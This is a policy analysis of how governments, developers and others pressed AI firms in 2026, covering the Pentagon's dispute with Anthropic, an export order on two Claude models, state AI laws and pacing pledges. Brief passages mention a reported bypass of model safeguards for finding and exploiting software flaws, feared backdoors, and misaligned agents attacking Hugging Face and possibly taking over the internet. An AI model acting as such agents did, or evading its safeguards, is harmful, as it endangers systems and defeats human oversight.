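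CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a research project that Amazon and Microsoft helped support, recommends that the EU develop a common model with middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. With the EU as a member, the coalition would survive a few defections. The report notes that middle powers tend to prefer soft law, such as guidelines, but a government cannot bar a product from its market for breaking a guideline.

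A small state might do better to ask for something the developer already does for the EU. If the state required a copy of the safety report that goes to the EU's AI Office, the developer would have almost no extra cost and little reason to leave. The state would have to protect the developer's secrets, and it would be relying on rules it did not write and the EU could postpone again.

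## How governments press developers on their own soil

The US government can influence most of the leading AI developers without closing a market to them, because their headquarters, staff and many of their largest customers are in the United States. It can stop buying from a developer, order it to deny foreigners access to a model, pass a law, or attach conditions to public money.

| Tool | Speed | Legal footing | Precision | Side effects |
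|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Days or weeks | Strong for changing supplier, disputed for blacklisting one | Names one company | Contractors have to remove its products |
| Export order to one company | Immediate | Largely untested for access to AI models | Names the model, but developers rarely know their users' nationality | Customers everywhere can lose access |
| Statute | Months or years | Strongest, unless a higher law overrides it | Covers every company above a threshold | Companies may arrange to stay below the threshold |
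| Funding conditions | Depends on when the money is due | Strong if the legislature set the condition, weak if officials added it | Affects only those who need the money | The people who should have benefited can lose out |

Officials can use the faster tools without the legislature's approval, which helps in an emergency but gives the target better grounds to sue. In 2026 the Trump administration used government purchasing and an export order against Anthropic less than four months apart. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits on how customers could use its models, while the Commerce Department wanted it to tighten them.

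### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude.

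In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk, shutting it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that the military could not do without it.

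Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic was refusing because Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and because AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the government should decide how the military uses its tools. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have prevented little that the Pentagon planned to do, and the dispute was mainly about who had the final say.

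Officials also worried that a supplier might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call it in real time for an exception to a limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to media reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before it acted that the company did not object to that use. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful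 military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to interfere with Anthropic's other customers.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. But on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close here".

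#### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explain the differences.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
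|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the label | 8 April: leaves the label in force |
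| Main ruling | 27 August: sets the label aside | 25 September: upholds the label, 2–1 |

In March the California judge, Rita Lin, also blocked Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. She wrote that they appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment of the company for its speech. At the hearing, government lawyers had already conceded that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, which contradicted Hegseth's announcement. The agency that buys for the civilian government restored Claude on 3 April.

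The D.C. Circuit was more cautious, leaving the ban in place but agreeing to hear the case quickly. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some lasting harm while waiting for a decision. But it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

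Lin had the government's full record by August, and she found it thin. The whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael had written after the public announcements. He had warned that Claude might contain backdoors and that Anthropic might disable it during a battle. The government later backed away from this warning because Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running on military systems. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust Anthropic, and Michael's memo blamed much of that distrust on the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about saboteurs.

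A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law applies to what a supplier does to its product, whatever the supplier's motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into each new version of Claude, and the majority counted this as manipulating it. Anthropic's lack of a remote "kill switch" did not change the result, because the Pentagon will need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so it should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

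The majority is right that Congress left the word "adversary" out of the 2018 law, but it reads the law so broadly that it is hard to see which suppliers are excluded. National Law Review points out that a software company could count as a supply chain risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and whether the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. This question is much like Dahl's test of power. Lin thought it would not have, because officials had given the company a Top Secret clearance while the same limits were in force. The appeal judges thought it would have, because the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic through years of public campaigning for AI safety and acted only when the company refused the contract term. That refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another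 supplier much better than it explains why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

Parnell said the September ruling "completely validates the Department's position", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and the Pentagon can continue removing Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small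 basis for a forecast.

For now, the Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude and can bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The courts have not let the Pentagon bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside that work, and Lin ruled against most of the other agencies that had dropped the company on Trump's order.

#### What the threat was worth

The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to change its terms, although it had threatened a large loss. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. One reason to hold out against such a threat is that a court may stop the government from carrying it out. A developer can include this in the test from earlier by multiplying the expected loss by *q*, its estimate of the chance that the measure survives in court:

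*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blacklisting would cost a developer $4 billion and that giving up its limits would cost it $2 billion, because staff and customers would leave. The developer is 80% sure that the government will act. If it thinks the blacklisting has a 40% chance of surviving in court, its expected loss from refusing is about $1.3 billion, so it refuses. If it thinks the chance is 90%, the expected loss is about $2.9 billion, so it gives in. The September ruling therefore gives the Pentagon more leverage over the next developer, even though it came too late to affect Anthropic's decision. This calculation understates the pressure somewhat, because some customers leave before any court rules.

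It also assumes that complying removes the danger of punishment. But Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by signing the contract, because the government told her that the company might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said.

The Pentagon may still have got what it wanted from other companies. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. But if those alternatives were good, the Pentagon did not need Anthropic to give in, and punishing it added little to the military's choice of tools. Michael's email of 4 March also suggests that private talks had been making more progress than public threats.

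The pressure on Anthropic also burdened other companies. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency. Contractors are still unsure what the surviving ban covers. It applies to products they use "as part of the performance of the contract", but according to National Law Review, it is unclear whether that includes an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude. Some contractors may stop using Claude entirely to be safe, which would give the Pentagon part of the wider boycott that Lin had ruled unlawful.

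The dispute matters to AI safety because the Pentagon demanded the removal of two safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former national security officials argue that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a blacklisting. Developers could still keep limits that the Pentagon doesn't mind, or stay out of military work. The ruling puts the most pressure on developers that want both government contracts and rules of their own.

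### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The two were the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed.

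According to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards that would let people use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence.

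The letter applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because, it said, it could not block foreign users alone at short notice. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so checking a user's location would not have been enough. Even Anthropic's foreign employees in America needed a licence. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software or from automated agents, so the developer may have no direct contact with the person behind them. To block only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to learn the nationality of its customers' employees and, in some cases, of its customers' customers.

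The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that there was a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but considers the department's use of these powers unprecedented in several ways:

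- Officials had previously sought to control a model's trained parameters, but never the model itself.
- They treated using a model over the internet as an export, although official opinions since 2009 had advised that remote use of software is not one.
- They applied a regulation about particular countries to every foreigner in the world, including citizens of close allies.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, soon sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The argument was serious, but lawsuits are slow, and an order like this can shut down a product in a day.

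On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order with a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, although that version has more safeguards, so the public regained access later than the vetted organisations did. This makes sense if officials were worried mainly about who was using the model. It also gave defenders some time to repair their systems before a wider release.

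Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June. According to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick added that he could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

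The promise to report malicious activity is the most useful of these, because the government may learn of attacks it would otherwise miss. The other promises are vague, and Lutnick's summary includes no test that a model must pass and no deadline for fixing a flaw. A developer could meet much of what was promised by doing what a careful company would do anyway, and only the Commerce Department can decide whether the developer has complied. But because the department can restore the order, it keeps some leverage over future releases.

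The order may also have influenced OpenAI. Ten days before the letter, Trump had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could offer the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, and at the government's request it released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman said this was not quite the process the company thought best. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but the request was probably harder to refuse because the company had just seen what could happen to a developer whose model alarmed the government.

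### Why Anthropic accepted one demand and refused the other

The test's *C* was low in June because Anthropic could accept the Commerce Department's terms without giving up much. It had already said it wanted to prevent people from using its models for attacks, so promising to detect and report misuse fitted its public position. *C* was very high in February because the Pentagon asked Anthropic to abandon limits that the company described as essential to its purpose.

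Timing also gave Anthropic more reason to settle in June than in February. In February most of the loss was still to come, and Anthropic could hope that a court would prevent it. By June the loss had begun, and it grew every day that customers could not use the newest models. The Commerce Department could also stop the loss at once by withdrawing a letter, and it did so when Anthropic agreed to its terms. But Trump and Hegseth had announced a permanent break. Hegseth called his decision final, which gave Anthropic less reason to bargain and would have made it embarrassing for him to settle.

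Export orders have disadvantages too. Commerce officials shut off two models for everyone to keep them from foreign intelligence services. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products, including those with no foreign staff, lost it without warning, and some European politicians called the order a reason to depend less on American AI. The department could have caused less disruption by publishing a rule for all developers that listed which abilities would require a licence. Mayer Brown notes that the department has a regulatory category for controlling new technologies in this way. A general rule would also have prevented officials from using an obscure letter to favour one developer over another, although they could not have issued such a rule in a day.

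### State laws and federal pressure on the states

A statute avoids much of this uncertainty, but Congress has not passed one for frontier models. The rules that bind developers come from the states, chiefly California, New York and Illinois. The direct penalties are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue. These laws probably influence developers more through publicity and the risk that a developer's own published framework will be used against it in court after an accident.

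The Trump administration wants a single national standard with few duties, and it has been pressing states to repeal or abandon their AI laws. The states are therefore under pressure from the federal government while putting pressure on developers themselves. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is known as pre-emption. But a president cannot create such a law alone, and Congress has so far refused to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

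#### Lawsuits, grants and letters

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal programme that expands high-speed internet access. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, proposed declaring in a policy statement that some state AI laws are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

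The threat to withhold grants is weak against the states that matter most here. California's share of the whole internet programme was about $1.9 billion over several years, and the state spends more than $300 billion a year. The order also covers only the money left over after a state has paid for its networks. The loss may hurt a poorer state more, but few poor states have written laws on frontier models. Withholding the money would also hurt residents who have no influence over AI policy.

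The grant condition is also open to legal challenge. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In 2012 it stopped Congress from threatening to take away all of a state's existing funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, because the threat left states no real choice. The internet money is small enough to pass that test. But the Court has insisted that Congress state its conditions clearly, and Congress attached no condition about AI laws when it created the internet programme in 2021.

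Lawsuits seem to have had more effect, at least in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a broad law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one that mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC complains that this removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but Colorado's governor had asked for changes since he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it. The law also dealt mostly with discrimination, so this case is only indirect evidence of how a state would defend its rules on frontier models.

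In Utah the White House intervened before there was a law to challenge. Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill passed a House committee without opposition. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. The pressure was easy to apply and effective because it relied on party loyalty and needed no legal power. But in June Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican state senator with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

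The same approach has less effect on states run by Democrats, whose leaders have little reason to obey a letter from Trump's White House. Some may see defying it as good politics. There are now more of these states. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in the November 2026 elections Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, took full control of six more states, and won majorities in both houses of Congress.

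#### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

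A federal law of this kind is a ceiling, because states cannot demand more than it does. After the elections, Trahan proposed making it a floor, which would override only weaker state laws. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a 30-day one. Other comparisons would be harder, such as between a state law that requires an audit every year and a federal law that requires a more thorough audit every two years. Companies would probably ask the courts to decide which is more protective.

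*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which Fiefia objected to freezing state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep subjects such as children's safety and fraud for the states. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, answered that companies need one consistent set of rules, and that small businesses may leave states where compliance is too difficult. This is a fair concern about AI laws in general, but it has less force for frontier-model laws, which apply their heaviest duties only to developers with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. His association also estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035,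 but most of that is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

State laws give Congress leverage over the industry. Developers that dislike following several sets of rules may accept federal audits and incident reports in exchange for a ceiling, which would bar states from setting stricter rules. They have less reason to support a floor, which would add federal duties and leave stricter state laws in force. Trahan may therefore lose the support of the industry and of Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, but they would normally need 60 votes to pass such a bill against united opposition, and Trump could veto it.

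If Congress remains divided, the state laws will stay in force unless courts strike them down. By the end of November, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a ruling. New York's law takes effect in January, and developers would be taking a risk by waiting for the federal government to cancel it.

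## How developers press rival developers and governments

A company that builds its product on another company's model has to accept the model developer's terms. These forbid uses such as making weapons, and usually require the customer to enforce the same limits on its own users. If the customer breaks the terms, the developer can cut off its access within hours, without going to court. Developers can therefore impose safety rules on thousands of companies that no AI safety law covers.

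This leverage reaches so far because, as Cen and colleagues explain, a supplier near the start of the chain affects everyone who depends on it, including companies it has never dealt with, and can indirectly control the risks they run. But responsibility is harder to assign when several companies produce a result together. A developer that forbids a use in its terms can blame the customer after an accident, even if it never checked whether the customer complied.

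Ownership limits apply regardless of how a customer uses the model. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not sell, including China, even if they operate elsewhere. A Chinese-owned company therefore cannot regain access by testing its products more carefully. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, which is a security concern, and that they could use Claude to train competing models. The second concern is partly commercial, although a company that copies Claude's abilities may leave out its safeguards.

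OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor, which makes AI coding software, looks more like ordinary competition. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI was responding to the change of owner, which Cursor could not make up for by adding safeguards.

Anthropic had separated safety from competition more carefully a year earlier. In August 2025 it withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. It said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests. Later that month the two companies published the results of testing each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found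 worrying behaviour in two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Claude did less well at resisting attempts to get around its trained-in safeguards. Rivals can therefore help each other with testing while competing for customers, though in this case neither had to show the other an unreleased model.

A planner can judge whether such pressure concerns safety by asking what the target would have to do to regain access. The pressure concerns safety if a customer has to stop a dangerous use or add a safeguard, but not if it has to find a new owner or stop competing, even if the cut-off happens to reduce some risk.

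### What suppliers, insurers and investors ask for

Cloud companies could refuse to rent a large cluster to any developer that had not published a safety framework or let outsiders test its last model. Chip suppliers could put similar conditions in their sales contracts. In practice, cloud terms forbid crimes and cyberattacks, and suppliers check who owns their customers mostly because export law requires it. No large cloud company or chipmaker is widely known to have refused to supply a frontier developer because the developer's safety testing was poor.

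Amazon, Google and Microsoft have little reason to refuse computing power to developers in which they own shares, because refusing would cost them rent and reduce the value of their investments. Cen and colleagues also mention a more complicated arrangement called circular financing, in which company A invests in B, B in C, and C in A. An investor in such a circle has plenty of influence over the others but would hurt itself by using it.

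Insurers have a better motive, since they pay when something goes wrong. They could offer cover only to companies that pass an audit, much as they charge less for buildings with sprinklers. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has built its business on this idea. Large insurers have tended to avoid the risk instead, and in late 2025 several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies. A company without cover bears its own losses, which may make it more careful, but an exclusion gives it no guidance on which safeguards to adopt.

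When a developer sells shares to the public, investors gain leverage because they can sue if its prospectus is false. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its prospectus disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect its parameters from theft, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Investors can use this information to demand more caution or less, and those who bought shares for fast growth may well want less.

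### When a firm should hold back

A developer can try to influence a rival through a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back only if the rival does too. A simple game shows when this can work. Suppose two firms must each decide whether to delay a more capable model until its safeguards are ready or to race ahead without them. The invented payoffs below combine profit and safety, with the firm's payoff listed first in each cell and its rival's second.

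| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both firms do best if both hold back, but a firm that holds back alone gets nothing. Let *h* be the firm's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Its expected payoffs are

holding back: 4*h* + 0(1 − *h*) = 4*h*

racing: 3*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + *h*

The firm should hold back only if 4*h* > 2 + *h*, that is, if *h*, the chance that its rival holds back, is above two thirds. Two firms that each put that chance at 60% will race, although both would prefer that neither did.

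Promises can help here because a firm that expects its rival to hold back gets 4 by keeping its own promise and 3 by breaking it. Each firm therefore only has to convince the other that it will hold back. Inspection makes this easier because if outside evaluators would quickly reveal that one firm had started racing, the other could resume before it fell far behind. Holding back alone might then be worth 1 instead of 0, which would lower the threshold for *h* from two thirds to one half.

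Getting every rival to hold back is harder when there are more of them. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each deciding independently, and any one of them can spoil the outcome by racing. For the chance that all four hold back to exceed two thirds, each must be just over 90% likely to hold back.

Suppose the payoff from racing alone is 5 because the winner takes most of the market. The expected payoff from racing becomes 5*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 2 + 3*h*. Holding back is better only if *h* is above 2, which is impossible because *h* is a probability. Each firm would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so a promise to hold back helps only if somebody enforces it. A penalty of *F* on any firm that races lowers the threshold to 2 − *F*. With a penalty of 1.5, a firm should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to, and with a penalty above 2 it should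 always hold back. If inspectors catch only half of the firms that race, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

Firms that compete over many models can do some of this enforcement themselves, by racing in every round after a rival cheats. The cheater gets 5 once and 2 in each later round, instead of 4 every time. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, cheating leaves it worse off when *d* is above one third. But this threat fails against a firm that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead, because that firm doesn't care much about later rounds. A firm might expect this of a model that could greatly speed up the development of its successors.

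### From the pause pledge to the pacing proposal

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to hold back models that were too dangerous for its existing safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The company loosened the details over time. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a promise to define the company's fourth safety level, including its warning signs, before training models at the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had set general capability thresholds for the fourth level but had not published the detailed warning signs. The company replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy.

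In February 2026 Anthropic made a larger change by dropping its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A firm in the game would behave roughly this way after deciding that its rivals were unlikely to hold back, since keeping the old promise risked the payoff of 0. A fast-growing company would also do this once a promise had become expensive, and the change alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

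The new condition is a poor basis for cooperation. If two equally advanced companies both adopted it, neither would have a lead, so neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models were. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which is closer to the conditional commitment in the game. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic would never have to slow down because at least one rival would always refuse.

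In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) tried to get around this problem in September by separating what one company could do alone from what required others to act. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn how a dangerous one might behave, but that an extra year or two of research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

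His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In the game's terms, this was a sensible first step, because a developer gives up far less by accepting evaluators than by pausing, and evaluators can make later promises easier to check. Limits on pace are harder to arrange because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that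 companies should nevertheless start setting standards together while legislators work on a law.

OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly pledged to give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the dangers that worried Amodei most, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

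Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Two weeks later Meta signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. So Meta seems to object more to a common pace than to outside scrutiny. That objection is still enough to defeat a pledge that needs every developer to take part, unless the others decide that Meta is too far behind to matter.

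### What the companies have done since September

Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than OpenAI has. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined passages. METR can publicly dispute those cuts without revealing what they contain.

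SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should do this job, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They are right to worry, because an evaluator that could lose a large contract has a reason to avoid upsetting its client.

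On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company. But OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds, and Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

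The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. This seems fair, since the evaluators need permission for each conversation with OpenAI staff, and few employees do. It is hard to say how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI. OpenAI was under pressure over the Hugging Face attack, California had just sued it, and it linked the assessments to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. Anthropic's commitment probably influenced the form of the assessments more than OpenAI's decision to allow them.

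On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

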